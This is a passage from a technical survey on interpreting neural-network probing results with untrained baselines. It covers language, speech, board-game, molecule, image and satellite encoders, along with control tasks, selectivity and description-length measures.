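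A gap between the trained and untrained networks may also come from badly scaled activations in the untrained one, which can handicap a probe that penalizes large weights. A similar problem appeared in research on continued training. In *Rethinking Pre-pretraining*, Stern, Rocktäschel and colleagues (2026) reproduced a reported benefit of training a language model on synthetic patterns before text, a 5.4% improvement in perplexity (a measure of how well a model predicts text). They then reduced the standard deviation of the initial word vectors from 1 to 0.02. Both versions improved, but the one without synthetic training improved more, which closed the gap. In other runs, which gave the synthetic stage extra compute, some benefit remained after better initialization when text was scarce. The experiment shows how a poorly initialized baseline can inflate an apparent benefit, although it did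 not involve frozen encoders.

### Three imaginary encoders

An encoder that copies its input keeps all the information in a review, so a probe on its vectors scores whatever the raw input allows, but nobody would say that the encoder had learned sentiment. The same reasoning about information applies to BERT, whose vectors cannot hold more information about a property than the sentence does, by the data processing inequality. Pimentel and colleagues showed that they also hold no less if no two sentences receive the same vectors, because the sentence could then be recovered with unlimited computing power. *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible* (Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues, 2025) proves that this condition holds for decoder-only transformers, the design used in GPT-2. The distance between two prompts' vectors is a smooth function of the weights, of a kind that is either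 zero everywhere or zero only on a set of weights with no volume. For any two different prompts, some weights give them different vectors, so the distance is not zero everywhere. Random weights therefore separate the prompts with probability one, and the paper proves that ordinary training preserves this. The claim that the activations contain information about sentiment is thus as true before training as after it, and no probe score counts for or against it.

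A network trained to reproduce its input might also score several points higher than its untrained counterpart because it has learned to copy the words more cleanly. A raw-input baseline can be used to detect this, since it would score just as well as the trained network.

**A scrambler that can be reversed.** This encoder encrypts each review, so it also loses nothing, but a linear probe on its output does no better than guessing. Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, use encryption to motivate a measure that depends on who is reading. Let *V* be the set of permitted predictors, and let *H*ᵥ(*Y*) and *H*ᵥ(*Y* | *X*) be the lowest average log loss that any of them can achieve on *Y* without and with *X*. The usable information is

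*I*ᵥ(*X* → *Y*) = *H*ᵥ(*Y*) − *H*ᵥ(*Y* | *X*)

Usable information equals ordinary mutual information if *V* contains every possible predictor, and the copier and the scrambler then provide the same amount. If *V* contains only linear probes, the scrambler provides almost none. Unlike mutual information, usable information can increase through computation, so training can raise it. When the score is the negative log loss, the training gain estimates how much more usable information the trained encoder provides than the untrained one.

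Suppose a trained network scrambles its vectors at one layer and unscrambles them at the next. Its behaviour is unchanged, but a linear probe between the two layers falls to chance and ties with a probe on an untrained network that is also at chance. This tie gives no information about what the network learned. Real networks probably don't scramble their vectors this way, but they may well store a property in a form that a linear probe misses, which is why *Excess Separability* treats a negative probe result as weak evidence that the property is absent.

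To show that a gain came from learning about language, a study needs a control network trained on an unrelated task as well as an untrained one. Suppose an encoder trained to delete repeated symbols from meaningless strings scores 84% on the reviews, as does the encoder trained on text, while untrained copies score 79%. Training produced the 5-point gain, but learning about language was not necessary for it. In *Insights into Pre-training via Simpler Synthetic Tasks*, Wu, Li and Liang (2022) found a partial version of this result with fine-tuned networks. They trained a small language model to turn strings such as "a a c b a b" into "a c b", then fine-tuned it on six tasks, including summarization and code translation. On average, it gained 65% of the benefit of pretraining on text. Drawing each weight matrix at random, with the same mean and standard deviation as the matching matrix in a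 synthetically trained network, gave 39% of the benefit, and lowering a single starting value in the normalization layers gave 21%. A researcher with only an untrained baseline would attribute all of these gains to training on text.

### Useful features and useful training

Features can be useful even if training didn't make them so. If a linear classifier uses them to sort 84% of new reviews correctly, they are useful for sorting reviews, whatever an untrained copy of the network scores. ROCKET's random filters are useful in the same way. To show that training made the features useful, the trained network has to score higher than the untrained one. A tie refutes that claim for that task and classifier, to within the precision of the measurement, and means the group could have skipped the pretraining.

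If a claim is only about the score, a tie with an untrained network is decisive. A claim such as "the encoder learned sentiment" goes beyond the score, so a tie removes support for it without refuting it. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* lists this mismatch between the measured quantity and the claim as a common failure. Its example is citing a concept's linear decodability as evidence that the network computes it.

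The table shows how these distinctions apply to possible results for the review encoder. Guessing scores 50%, and the differences shown are assumed to be larger than the variation between random draws.

| Trained | Untrained | What the result supports | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| 51% | 51% | This probe cannot read sentiment from either network | Whether the trained network holds it in another form |
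| 84% | 84% | The features are useful, and training was not needed for this score | Whether training changed something the probe misses |
| 99% | 99% | The test is too easy to compare the networks | Whether a harder test would separate them |
| 60% | 51% | Training made sentiment somewhat easier to read | Whether the cause is simpler, such as word frequency |
| 84% | 79% | Training helped, but most of the score above chance did not need it | Whether the gain is larger on difficult reviews |
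| 84% | 55% | Training made sentiment much easier to read | Whether other training would do the same, and whether the network uses the information |
| 75% | 79% | Training made sentiment harder for this probe to read | Whether another layer or probe would show a gain |

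## Decoding properties from untrained text, speech and molecule encoders

In 2018, two groups ran the same probes on untrained and trained language encoders, and both found the untrained encoders surprisingly close behind. One reason was that some of the untrained encoders took trained word vectors as input. Another was that a probe with plenty of labels can memorize much of a task, which led researchers to change how they score probes.

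### Ten tests of sentence encoders

Conneau, Kruszewski and colleagues (2018), in *What you can cram into a single vector*, built ten tasks in which a probe must predict a property of a sentence from the sentence's vector. Some properties are superficial, such as the sentence's length or which of 1,000 listed words it contains. Others are grammatical, such as the tense of the main verb or the depth of the parse tree (the diagram of how phrases nest inside each other). In three tasks, the probe must detect sentences in which the researchers swapped two neighbouring words, replaced a noun or verb, or reversed two clauses. Each task has 100,000 sentences for fitting the probe and 10,000 for testing it.

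One of their encoders was a bidirectional LSTM. An LSTM updates a vector with each word it reads, and a bidirectional LSTM reads the sentence from both ends. The version in the table below then keeps the largest value that each number in the vectors reaches anywhere in the sentence. The group trained the encoder on seven tasks, including translation, and also ran it with random weights.

Every version, trained or random, started from the same 300-dimensional fastText word vectors, which had already been trained on text. The "untrained" encoder was therefore random only above the word vectors. Averaging those vectors over a sentence, without any encoder, gives a rough idea of how much they contribute.

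| Task | Guessing | Averaged word vectors | Untrained encoder | Encoder trained on English–French translation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentence length | 20.0% | 66.6% | 73.3% | 80.1% |
| Which word it contains | 0.5% | 91.6% | 88.8% | 58.3% |
| Depth of parse tree | 17.9% | 37.1% | 46.2% | 51.7% |
| Top-level phrases | 5.0% | 68.1% | 71.8% | 81.9% |
| Swapped neighbours | 50.0% | 50.8% | 70.6% | 73.7% |
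| Tense | 50.0% | 89.1% | 89.2% | 89.5% |
| Subject singular or plural | 50.0% | 82.1% | 85.8% | 90.3% |
| Object singular or plural | 50.0% | 79.8% | 81.9% | 89.1% |
| Replaced word | 50.0% | 54.2% | 73.3% | 73.2% |
| Reversed clauses | 50.0% | 54.8% | 68.3% | 75.4% |

For tense, the averaged word vectors account for 39.1 of the 39.5 points that the trained encoder gains over guessing. Word vectors reflect the tense of each verb. In 95.2% of the test sentences, the main verb has the sentence's most common tense, so a probe can do well without finding the main verb.

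Averaging word vectors discards word order, so the averaged vectors score at chance on detecting swapped neighbouring words, while the untrained LSTM scores 70.6%. Conneau and colleagues point out that an LSTM multiplies its running vector by the same random matrix at every step, which roughly marks each word's position.

Training the encoder on translation made it much harder for the probe to tell which word a sentence contains, and training it to reproduce its input cut the probe's score on this task to 17.5%. Across the other nine tasks, the average score is 38.1% for guessing, 64.7% for the averaged word vectors, 73.4% for the untrained LSTM encoder and 78.3% for the trained one. Of the 40 points above chance, about 27 come from the word vectors, 9 from the untrained LSTM and 5 from training it. The split between word vectors and LSTM is rough, because the LSTM also gives the probe a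 longer vector than the word average does.

These proportions come from one architecture. Conneau's group also tested a convolutional encoder, which averaged 63.6% on the same nine tasks when untrained, slightly less than the word vectors alone. After the same translation training it reached 75.1%, a gain of 11.5 points, compared with 5 for the previous encoder.

The largest gains in the study came from training the LSTM to output parse trees, which raised its score on top-level phrases to 89.6%. Conneau and colleagues think these gains are probably an artifact, because the same automatic parser produced both the training data and the answers to several probing tasks. The encoder scored above the estimated human limit on most of these tasks, which suggests that it had learned the parser's mistakes.

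### More labels help the untrained network

In *Language Modeling Teaches You More Syntax than Translation Does*, Zhang and Bowman (2018) trained LSTMs on several tasks, including translation and language modelling (predicting the next word), and compared them with LSTMs whose weights were all random, including the word vectors. Their probe had one hidden layer of 1,000 units and predicted a tag for each word.

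They used two sets of tags: 45 parts of speech and 1,327 CCG supertags, which specify what a word combines with. For example, the supertag of "was" in "she was running the office" indicates that it needs a verb phrase on its right and a subject on its left. Supertags depend more on context, so giving each word its most frequent tag is right 89.9% of the time for parts of speech but only 71.6% for supertags.

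Zhang and Bowman fitted the probes on all the labelled sentences, on 10% of them and on 1%. The table shows probe accuracy on the first LSTM layer, averaged over two random draws for the untrained network. The trained network is a bidirectional language model trained on 63 million sentences.

| Tags | Labels used | Most frequent tag | Untrained | Trained | Training gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
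| Parts of speech | All | 89.9% | 93.8% | 96.7% | 3 points |
| Parts of speech | 10% | 88.6% | 90.6% | 96.0% | 5 points |
| Parts of speech | 1% | 81.8% | 74.5% | 94.8% | 20 points |
| Supertags | All | 71.6% | 85.4% | 93.0% | 8 points |
| Supertags | 10% | 68.3% | 77.0% | 90.1% | 13 points |
| Supertags | 1% | 62.3% | 61.5% | 83.9% | 22 points |

Every row for a given set of tags used the same networks, yet the gain on parts of speech was seven times as large with 1% of the labels as with all of them. Zhang and Bowman suspected that a probe trained on many labels learns which words occur near each other and memorizes the tags for each combination. This would work on an untrained network as long as the neighbouring words can be identified from its vectors.

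They tested this by fitting probes to predict a nearby word from the vector, choosing from about 1,000 possible words. The probes were more accurate on the untrained LSTMs than on any trained one. The trained networks were still better at tagging, so that advantage must come from something other than word identity.

The amount of labelled data can determine whether a trained network scores above or below an untrained one. With all the labels, an LSTM trained to reproduce its input scored 91.8% on parts of speech, 2 points below the untrained network. With 1% of the labels, it scored 80.1%, almost 6 points above the untrained network.

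Earlier researchers had found that parts of speech can be predicted better from the first layer of a translation network than from the second. The untrained LSTMs showed the same pattern. The first layer scored 93.8% and the second 90.4%, so the pattern may have more to do with stacking LSTM layers than with training on translation.

### Random encoders on practical tasks

In *No Training Required*, Wieting and Kiela (2019) asked how much training the encoder helps on tasks such as classifying the sentiment of a review or the type of a question. They built three random encoders on top of pretrained word vectors. The first multiplies each word vector by a random matrix and pools the results. The second is a random bidirectional LSTM. The third is an echo state network, a random recurrent network whose settings make the influence of earlier words fade.

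They compared these with two well-known trained encoders. SkipThought learns by predicting the sentences before and after a given one, and took about a month to train. InferSent learns from many sentence pairs that people labelled by whether one sentence follows from the other. All the encoders fed the same kind of linear classifier. The averages below cover ten tasks, eight scored by accuracy and two by correlation with human ratings (times 100).

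| What the classifier reads | Numbers per sentence | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| Averaged word vectors | 300 | 79.9 |
| Random projection | 4,096 | 81.8 |
| Random LSTM | 4,096 | 81.8 |
| Echo state network | 4,096 | 82.7 |
| SkipThought | 4,800 | 82.4 |
| InferSent | 4,096 | 84.5 |

Wieting and Kiela report that InferSent beat random encoders by an average of 1.7 points, while SkipThought trailed them by 0.4. These figures compare each trained encoder with the best of three random encoders on each task, which favours the random encoders. The gain from training is 2.8 points when InferSent is compared with the random LSTM, the closest of the three to an untrained InferSent. SkipThought's result is harder to interpret because that encoder used older word vectors.

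The random projection adds no information to the word vectors, but it beats their average by 2 points, and by 7 points on question classification. It gives the classifier 4,096 inputs instead of 300, and so more weights to fit. Wieting and Kiela therefore recommend comparing a trained encoder with a random one whose output vectors are the same length.

They also ran Conneau's ten probing tasks. The trained encoders had their largest advantages on the tasks where word order matters. SkipThought detected reversed clauses 68.9% of the time, compared with 60.3% for the echo state network. The gap was smaller on tense, at 90.2% and 86.6%. The encoders had therefore learned something about sentence structure from training that the practical tasks mostly didn't require.

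Conneau's untrained LSTM detected replaced words 73.3% of the time, which the group took as evidence that the architecture builds in useful assumptions about language, but Wieting and Kiela's random LSTM scored 49.7%, no better than guessing. Conneau's LSTM also scored between 73.2% and 73.6% after six of its seven kinds of training, and such uniform scores suggest a quirk of the set-up. One possible cause is padding, the filler symbols that make sentences in a batch equally long. Wieting and Kiela found that the original InferSent results were computed with padding included in the pooling step, and they warn that such details can favour some methods on some tasks.

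### Control tasks and selectivity

Zhang and Bowman limited memorization by giving the probe fewer labels. Hewitt and Liang instead measured it, with the arbitrary-label tasks that they call control tasks. They drew the labels from the same distribution as the real parts of speech, and each word kept its label in every sentence. They define

selectivity = accuracy on the real task − accuracy on the control task

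On ELMo's first layer, the linear probe's accuracies of 97.2% and 71.2% give a selectivity of 26.0 points, compared with only 4.5 points for the probe with a hidden layer. Hewitt and Liang recommend choosing probes with high selectivity, which here means the linear one.

This addresses the problem Zhang and Bowman found. If an untrained network does well only because its vectors encode which words are present, a probe will predict arbitrary labels almost as accurately as real ones, so selectivity will be low.

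Selectivity can also be low because a representation suits the control task better than the real one. A two-hidden-layer probe on ELMo's lexical layer, which gives each word a vector before the network processes the context, scores 93.7% on real tags and 96.3% on arbitrary ones. Selectivity is therefore −2.6 points, even though the vectors clearly carry information about parts of speech. A context-free vector is enough to determine a word's arbitrary label, but the real tag of a word such as "love" depends on context.

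A control task can also be too easy. Hernandez and Andreas (2021), in *The Low-Dimensional Linear Geometry of Contextualized Word Representations*, tested whether a probe could find which word each word depends on grammatically. Their control task had only three possible answers, and on BERT's first layer the probe scored 80% on the control task and 71% on the real one.

### Counting bits

Voita and Titov's bit count combines how well a probe does with how hard it is to fit. Suppose a sender has the vectors and the labels, and must send the labels in as few bits as possible to a receiver who has only the vectors. If both have the same probe, a label to which the probe gives probability *p* takes log₂(1/*p*) bits. A label with probability 0.5 takes 1 bit, and one with probability 0.99 takes 0.014 bits.

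The receiver doesn't have the probe at the start, so the cost must include the probe as well. The online code does this without sending any weights:

1. The sender transmits a small first block of labels at full cost, log₂ *K* bits each, where *K* is the number of possible labels.
2. Both sides fit the same probe, from the same random seed, on the labels sent so far.
3. The sender uses that probe to compress the next block.
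4. They repeat the last two steps until the receiver has all the labels.

The total length, in bits, is

*L* = *t*₁ log₂ *K* − Σᵢ log₂ *p*ᵢ(*Y*ᵢ₊₁ | *X*ᵢ₊₁)

Here *t*₁ is the number of labels in the first block, *X*ᵢ₊₁ and *Y*ᵢ₊₁ are the vectors and labels of block *i* + 1, and *p*ᵢ is the probability given by the probe fitted on blocks 1 to *i*. The sum runs from the first block to the second-to-last.

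*Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* applies this to about 950,000 tagged words. The first block holds 0.1% of them, and each later block roughly doubles the total. The 950 labels in the first block take about 5,000 bits to encode. The table compares ELMo's results on real parts of speech and on arbitrary labels, using a probe with two hidden layers of 1,000 units.

| ELMo layer | Accuracy, real | Accuracy, arbitrary | Kilobits, real | Kilobits, arbitrary |
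|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lexical layer | 93.7% | 96.3% | 173 | 302 |
| First LSTM layer | 97.5% | 91.9% | 96 | 515 |
| Second LSTM layer | 97.3% | 89.4% | 115 | 717 |

On the first LSTM layer, accuracy on the real tags and accuracy on the arbitrary labels differ by less than 6 points, but the arbitrary labels take more than five times as many bits. On the lexical layer, the probe is more accurate on the arbitrary labels than on the real tags, yet the arbitrary labels still take more bits. The probe eventually learns them, but it has to see examples of each word first, and each label sent before then takes many bits. Real tags take fewer bits because they follow patterns that carry over to words the probe has not yet seen.

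The method also removes the need to choose how much labelled data to use. Zhang and Bowman's untrained LSTM caught up with trained encoders only when the probe had many labels. The online code's total includes the early blocks, where the probe has seen few labels and such a network does badly.

Voita and Titov's other method, the variational code, directly counts the bits needed to describe the probe's weights. It gives 85 and 470 kilobits for the first LSTM layer, close to the online figures. Conclusions based on accuracy changed with probe size, but code lengths were stable across ten probe settings.

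Voita and Titov also compared trained ELMo with a version that kept the trained lexical layer but had random weights above it. Like Conneau's untrained encoder, this network contains some trained weights, so the comparison measures only what training added to the layers that process context. They conclude more broadly that accuracy does not substantially favour pretrained representations over random ones, and that code length distinguishes them better. Differences in code length still need careful interpretation, because badly scaled activations in the random network may also slow a probe's learning.

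### Speech and board games

Chrupała, Higy and Alishahi (2020), in *Analyzing analytical methods*, analyzed trained and untrained speech networks in two ways. They fitted probes to predict phonemes, the basic sounds of a language, and measured whether utterances with similar phonemes had similar activations. They applied both methods to activations covering a few milliseconds of sound and to activations pooled over a whole utterance. They concluded that reporting results for randomly initialized networks is crucial, and that the pooled analyses gave more consistent results. This is plausible, since a short stretch of sound already contains much information about its phoneme, which a random network may preserve.

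The effect of training is much clearer in a study of the board game Othello. In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) trained a small transformer, Othello-GPT, to predict legal moves from lists of earlier moves. Its training data did not include the board or the rules. Probes with a hidden layer used the network's activations to predict whether each square was empty, black or white. Their error was 1.7% on the best layer of the trained network and about 26% on an untrained network.

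With linear probes, the error on the trained network stayed above 20%, so the gap between the trained and untrained networks nearly disappeared. *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* (Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg, 2023) showed that this result came from the choice of labels. The network tracked whose discs they were, so linear probes read the board almost perfectly when the discs were labelled as the current player's or the opponent's instead of as black or white.

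### A reversal in drug design

A S and colleagues published two versions of their study of a drug-design network, and only the later one has an untrained control. The network, SynFlowNet, builds molecules from purchasable ingredients and was rewarded during training for molecules with a high drug-likeness index. Its last layers form a graph transformer, which treats a molecule as a set of atoms linked by bonds. The researchers pooled the output over atoms to get 256 numbers for each of 32,054 molecules.

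In the November 2025 version, they used a sparse autoencoder to rewrite these vectors as 128 factors. One factor had a correlation of 0.76 with molecular size. A predictor using all the factors reached an *R*² of 0.92 for polarity, 0.71 for size and 0.25 for drug-likeness. They also fitted classifiers to detect 40 chemical groups and structural features from the vectors. Of these, 33 scored above 0.9 on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, and those for fluorine, chlorine, bromine and aromatic rings scored 1.0000.

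The researchers wrote that a high *R*² means "the model's embedding space is chemically grounded and not random". They also took the classifier results as evidence that the network's representations align closely with medicinal chemistry.

The August 2026 revision added a comparison with an untrained copy. The two nearly tied on drug-likeness (0.581 against 0.586), and the paper no longer presents the probes as evidence of learned chemistry. Its revised conclusion is that a high *R*² shows that a property is accessible, but not that training put it there, and that the architecture probably accounts for much of the score.

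This makes sense because the drug-likeness index is calculated from simple descriptors such as molecular weight, polarity and the number of aromatic rings. The network receives each atom's type as input, and pooling over atoms preserves something close to a count of each type, whatever the weights. The revision gives a similar explanation for the perfect scores on halogens.

The revision also corrects how the first version described its probes. The first version called the predictors on the 128 factors linear, but they were three-layer networks. It also called the chemical groups "linearly decodable", although the classifiers for them had three hidden layers. This matters for the comparison because flexible probes can extract more from random features.

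The researchers did not run the 40 classifiers on the untrained network, so the control doesn't cover everything the first version claimed. They now say the classifiers' scores need an untrained baseline before anyone attributes them to learning. They also split the molecules at random, so close chemical relatives could appear in both the fitting and test sets. The trained network they analysed no longer exists, but they have released its vectors and the untrained copy's, so others should be able to fit the missing classifiers.

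### Where training clearly helps

Hernandez and Andreas found large gaps in probe performance between trained and untrained BERT. In one task, the probe was given the vectors of two grammatically linked words and classified the relation between them as one of 45 types, such as subject or object. It scored 83% to 90% on the trained layers and 12% to 13% on the untrained ones.

In another task, the probe had to find which word each word depends on:

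| BERT layer | 0 | 1 | 4 | 8 | 12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained | 60% | 71% | 77% | 81% | 76% |
| Untrained | 52% | 50% | 48% | 43% | 36% |

At layer 0, which contains the word vectors before any processing of context, the trained network's accuracy is only 8 points higher than the untrained network's. Accuracy rises up to layer 8 in the trained network but falls with each layer in the untrained one, and by layer 12 the gap is 40 points. Comparing only the early layers would have missed most of the effect of training.

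The 12% on naming relations is surprisingly low. The trained word vectors alone reach 83%, so knowing which two words are involved is often enough to name the relation. Zhang and Bowman's probes could memorize random word vectors well enough to match the most-frequent-tag baseline. Untrained BERT adds a random vector for each position to the word vector, which makes memorizing harder, but the probe may also have failed to fit for technical reasons. The gap may therefore overstate how much less information the untrained vectors hold.

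Hernandez and Andreas also measured how many dimensions a probe needs. They compressed the vectors to fewer and fewer dimensions and recorded the smallest number at which accuracy stayed within 5 points of the best. To predict parts of speech, the probe needed 5 dimensions in layer 1 of trained BERT and 14 in the same layer of the untrained network. In layer 12 of trained BERT, it needed 10 dimensions for real parts of speech and 256 for arbitrary labels. Like description length, the number of dimensions separates these cases more clearly than accuracy alone.

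A more recent example avoids fitted probes altogether. To find a concept such as animals, *The Signs Were Always There* uses only whether each dimension is positive or negative. Let *p*₊ be the share of a concept's words for which a dimension is positive, and *p*₋ the share for the rest of the vocabulary. The dimension's score is

(1 + |*p*₊ − *p*₋|) / 2

If a dimension is positive for 90% of animal words and 30% of other words, its score is 0.8. A concept counts as found if some dimension scores at least 0.75. Little memorization is possible with 50 example words per concept and no weights to fit, which may partly explain why the untrained copies yielded so few concepts.

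The untrained copies' scores of 0.60 to 0.68 may partly reflect selection as well as similarities between input vectors. With thousands of dimensions to search, the best one will score fairly well by luck. When the researchers replaced the concepts with random sets of 50 words in the trained models, the 95th percentile of the best scores was 0.63 to 0.65.

They also searched for concepts without a list, by grouping words with similar signs. Starting from 200 words in each untrained model, they found no groups in Qwen or Gemma and one in Mistral. That group included "widely", "itched" and "installed" and had no apparent meaning. All these results come from a single random draw per model.

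## Random-initialization rows in image and video-game benchmarks

Many papers on image encoders include a results row labelled "random" or "Gaussian", which gives the score of the same architecture before training. The row was common in early work on self-supervised learning, in which a network learns from unlabelled images by solving a puzzle whose answer comes from the images themselves. On ImageNet, trained networks eventually scored far higher than untrained ones. On satellite images and video games the gap is often much smaller, and some trained networks score below random ones.

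### Linear evaluation

Self-supervised researchers usually compare encoders by linear evaluation, which is linear probing with an image classification task. *Colorful Image Colorization* (2016) introduced a layer-by-layer version on ImageNet that several later papers adopted:

1. Train a network on ImageNet photographs without their labels. In this case, the network sees a grayscale photograph and predicts its colours.
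2. Freeze the weights and record one layer's activations for each photograph, averaging neighbouring positions until fewer than 10,000 numbers remain.
3. Fit a linear classifier on these numbers, now using the labels, to sort the photographs into 1,000 classes.
4. Score the classifier on held-out photographs, and repeat for the other layers.

For the random-initialization row, researchers skip training and evaluate a network with random weights, keeping the other steps the same. *Split-Brain Autoencoders* (2016) reports these results for AlexNet, an image network with five convolutional layers, on a task where guessing would score 0.1%.

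| How the network was trained | Layer 1 | Layer 2 | Layer 3 | Layer 4 | Layer 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Not trained | 11.6% | 17.1% | 16.9% | 16.3% | 14.1% |
| To reproduce its input | 12.9% | 20.1% | 18.5% | 15.1% | 11.5% |
| To predict colours | 13.1% | 24.8% | 31.0% | 32.6% | 31.8% |
| To classify ImageNet, with labels | 19.3% | 36.3% | 44.2% | 48.3% | 50.5% |

At layer 5, the network trained to reproduce its input scores 2.6 points below random weights. Reproducing an image does not require features that distinguish dogs from trucks. The trained network's score is still 115 times the chance level, which would look like evidence of learning if the table had no random row.

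The gain from colorization is 1.5 points at layer 1 and 17.7 points at layer 5. These figures probably understate the gain, because the colorization network takes only grayscale photographs as input. *Colorful Image Colorization* found that random networks score about 6 points lower at every layer without colour, so a random network on grayscale input would be a fairer baseline.

### A 12% score from random layers

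*Deep Clustering for Unsupervised Learning of Visual Features* (Caron et al., 2018) notes that a classifier on top of a random AlexNet reaches 12% accuracy on ImageNet, 120 times the chance level. The figure comes from *Unsupervised Learning of Visual Representations by Solving Jigsaw Puzzles* (Noroozi and Favaro, 2016). Noroozi and Favaro trained a network to work out how the tiles of a photograph had been shuffled. They then froze some of AlexNet's layers and trained all the layers above them with ImageNet labels.

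| Frozen layers | 1 | 1–2 | 1–3 | 1–4 | 1–5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random weights | 48.5% | 41.0% | 34.8% | 27.1% | 12.0% |
| Weights from the jigsaw task | 54.7% | 52.8% | 49.7% | 45.3% | 34.6% |

The 12% therefore comes from a classifier with several trained layers. In *Split-Brain Autoencoders*, a linear classifier reached 14.1% on random layer-5 features. Since a multilayer classifier can in principle do at least as well as a linear one on the same features, the 12% probably reflects both the quality of the features and difficulty in fitting the classifier.

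The 34.8% obtained with three frozen random layers also suggests that Yosinski and colleagues got a near-chance result in a similar network because training failed, not because information was lost.

Caron and colleagues used the weak signal in random features to start their method, DeepCluster. It groups photographs whose vectors are similar, trains the network to predict each photograph's group, and regroups the photographs using the improved vectors. After 500 passes through ImageNet, the multilayer classifier reached 44.0%.

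"Deep Clustering for Unsupervised Learning of Visual Features" compares trained and random networks on PASCAL VOC, a collection of photographs showing 20 kinds of object. The score is mean average precision, which is high when a classifier ranks the photographs that contain an object above those that do not. With the convolutional layers frozen, DeepCluster scored 70.4% and a random network with the same edge-detecting preprocessing scored 29.0%. When all the layers were fine-tuned, the scores were 73.7% and 61.9%. The gap fell from 41 points to 12 because fine-tuning every layer of a random network amounts to training it from scratch.

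Random features did worst at finding other photographs of the same building. On a collection from Oxford, a random VGG-16 (a deeper convolutional network) scored 6.9%, while one trained with DeepCluster scored 61.0%. This task ranks photographs by the similarity of their vectors, so there is no fitted classifier to pick out the few useful directions in a random vector.

### Deeper networks and different classifiers

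*Scaling and Benchmarking Self-Supervised Visual Representation Learning* (2019), by Goyal and colleagues, includes results for randomly initialized versions of AlexNet and the deeper ResNet-50. At the last layer they tested, AlexNet scored 13.5% on ImageNet with random weights and 49.6% after training with labels. ResNet-50 scored 5.6% with random weights and 75.5% after training. The deeper network scored higher when trained but lower with random weights, so the gap nearly doubled, from 36 to 70 points.

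Goyal's group trained ResNet-50 on the jigsaw task with 14 million and with 100 million photographs. At the first layer tested, both versions scored 7.9%, below the random network's 9.6%. At the fourth, they scored 46.3% and 48.3%, while the random network scored 8.0%.

The classifier can also change the random row a great deal. On PASCAL VOC, Goyal and colleagues report about 8% for a random AlexNet at every layer, while Caron's group reports 33.2% for one on colour photographs with three trained layers on top. Those extra layers must explain part of the difference. Goyal's group also rescaled every vector to the same length before fitting a linear classifier, which may explain more of it. Deep random networks give all images similar vectors, and the differences left after rescaling may have been too small for the classifier to use.

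### Learning from a random network

Random weights had a larger role in *Bootstrap Your Own Latent* (Grill, Strub and colleagues, 2020), which introduced BYOL, a method for training an encoder to give similar vectors to two distorted versions of one photograph, such as two crops with altered colours. But a network can do this perfectly by giving every photograph the same vector. Other methods prevented this collapse by also pushing the vectors of different photographs apart.

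Grill and colleagues first prevented it with a target network, whose random weights never changed. A second network, the online network, saw one version of a photograph and had to predict the target's output for the other version. They minimized the squared distance between the prediction *q* and the target's output *z*′, after scaling both to length 1:

‖*q* − *z*′‖² = 2 − 2 cos(angle between *q* and *z*′)

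In the BYOL paper, a ResNet-50 trained to predict the outputs of a fixed, randomly initialized network reached 18.8% accuracy on ImageNet in linear evaluation, while the random network itself scored only 1.4%. Goyal et al. reported a higher score, 5.6%, for the last layer of a random ResNet-50, probably because their test kept a coarse grid of positions with about 8,000 numbers, whereas BYOL averages over all positions and leaves 2,048.

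It may seem odd that a network can learn so much from such a poor teacher. But the online network cannot simply copy the target's calculation, since it sees a different version of the photograph. If it extracts a vector *z*, the best possible prediction is the average of *z*′ given *z*, and the squared error that remains, leaving aside the rescaling, is

E[Σᵢ Var(*z*′ᵢ | *z*)]

This can fall only if *z* contains more information about what determines the target's output. Much of what the two versions share is the photograph's content, so training pushes the online network to represent that content and ignore the distortions. The random network's outputs also depend on the content, even though a linear classifier can barely predict the classes from them.

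Grill and colleagues call this result the core motivation for BYOL. If predicting a poor representation produces a better one, the better one can serve as the next target, and so on. Instead of replacing the target in stages, they moved its weights *ξ* slightly towards the online network's weights *θ* after every training step:

*ξ* ← *τξ* + (1 − *τ*)*θ*

With *τ* = 1 the target stays random, and with *τ* = 0 it copies the online network at every step. The table shows accuracy after 300 passes through the training data.

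| Starting value of *τ* | ImageNet accuracy |
|---|---|
| 1 (fixed random target) | 18.8% |
| 0.999 | 69.8% |
| 0.99 | 72.5% |
| 0.9 | 68.4% |
| 0 (immediate copy) | 0.3% |

After 1,000 passes, BYOL reached 74.3%, the best result at the time for a self-supervised ResNet-50. The fixed-target experiment is also a useful control. Training produced a 17.4-point gain over random weights even though the targets contained nothing that any network had learned, so such a gain does not require learned targets.

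### Satellite images

Random features look weak on ImageNet because its classes vary so much in viewpoint, size and background. The gap between random and trained networks can be small on simpler images. In Saxe and colleagues' study, the best random network came within about 6 points of the best trained one on CIFAR-10's small photographs. Satellite images also suit random features, since the camera always looks down from about the same distance.

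*Revisiting pre-trained remote sensing model benchmarks* (2023) compared an untrained ResNet-50, averaged over five seeds, with one pretrained on ImageNet and one pretrained on unlabelled satellite images. It classified each image using the labels of its five most similar training images instead of fitting a linear classifier. Another baseline used only the mean, standard deviation, minimum and maximum of each colour band. In the table, BigEarthNet and TreeSatAI scores are mean average precision and the rest are accuracy.

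| Dataset | Band statistics | Untrained | ImageNet | Satellite |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RESISC45, 45 kinds of scene, colour | 34.0% | 36.3% | 77.5% | 73.2% |
| EuroSAT, land cover, colour | 76.9% | 73.8% | 91.2% | 95.8% |
| EuroSAT, all bands | 89.6% | 87.2% | 89.8% | 93.7% |
| BigEarthNet, land cover, all bands | 71.3% | 66.3% | 65.9% | 70.2% |
| TreeSatAI, tree species, all bands | 51.6% | 48.5% | 41.3% | 44.1% |
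| SAT-6, land cover, all bands | 99.6% | 98.6% | 99.9% | 99.9% |

Training adds 37 to 41 points on RESISC45, where the classifier must recognize places such as airports from their layout. On TreeSatAI, the untrained network beats both pretrained ones. Bands outside the visible range, such as infrared, help distinguish plants. The band statistics alone beat all three networks, so average brightness seems to provide much of the information needed for classification. The ImageNet network was also at a disadvantage because it had learned filters for only three colours, which the researchers repeated for the other bands. A linear classifier might produce a different ranking, since it can learn to weight useful features more heavily.

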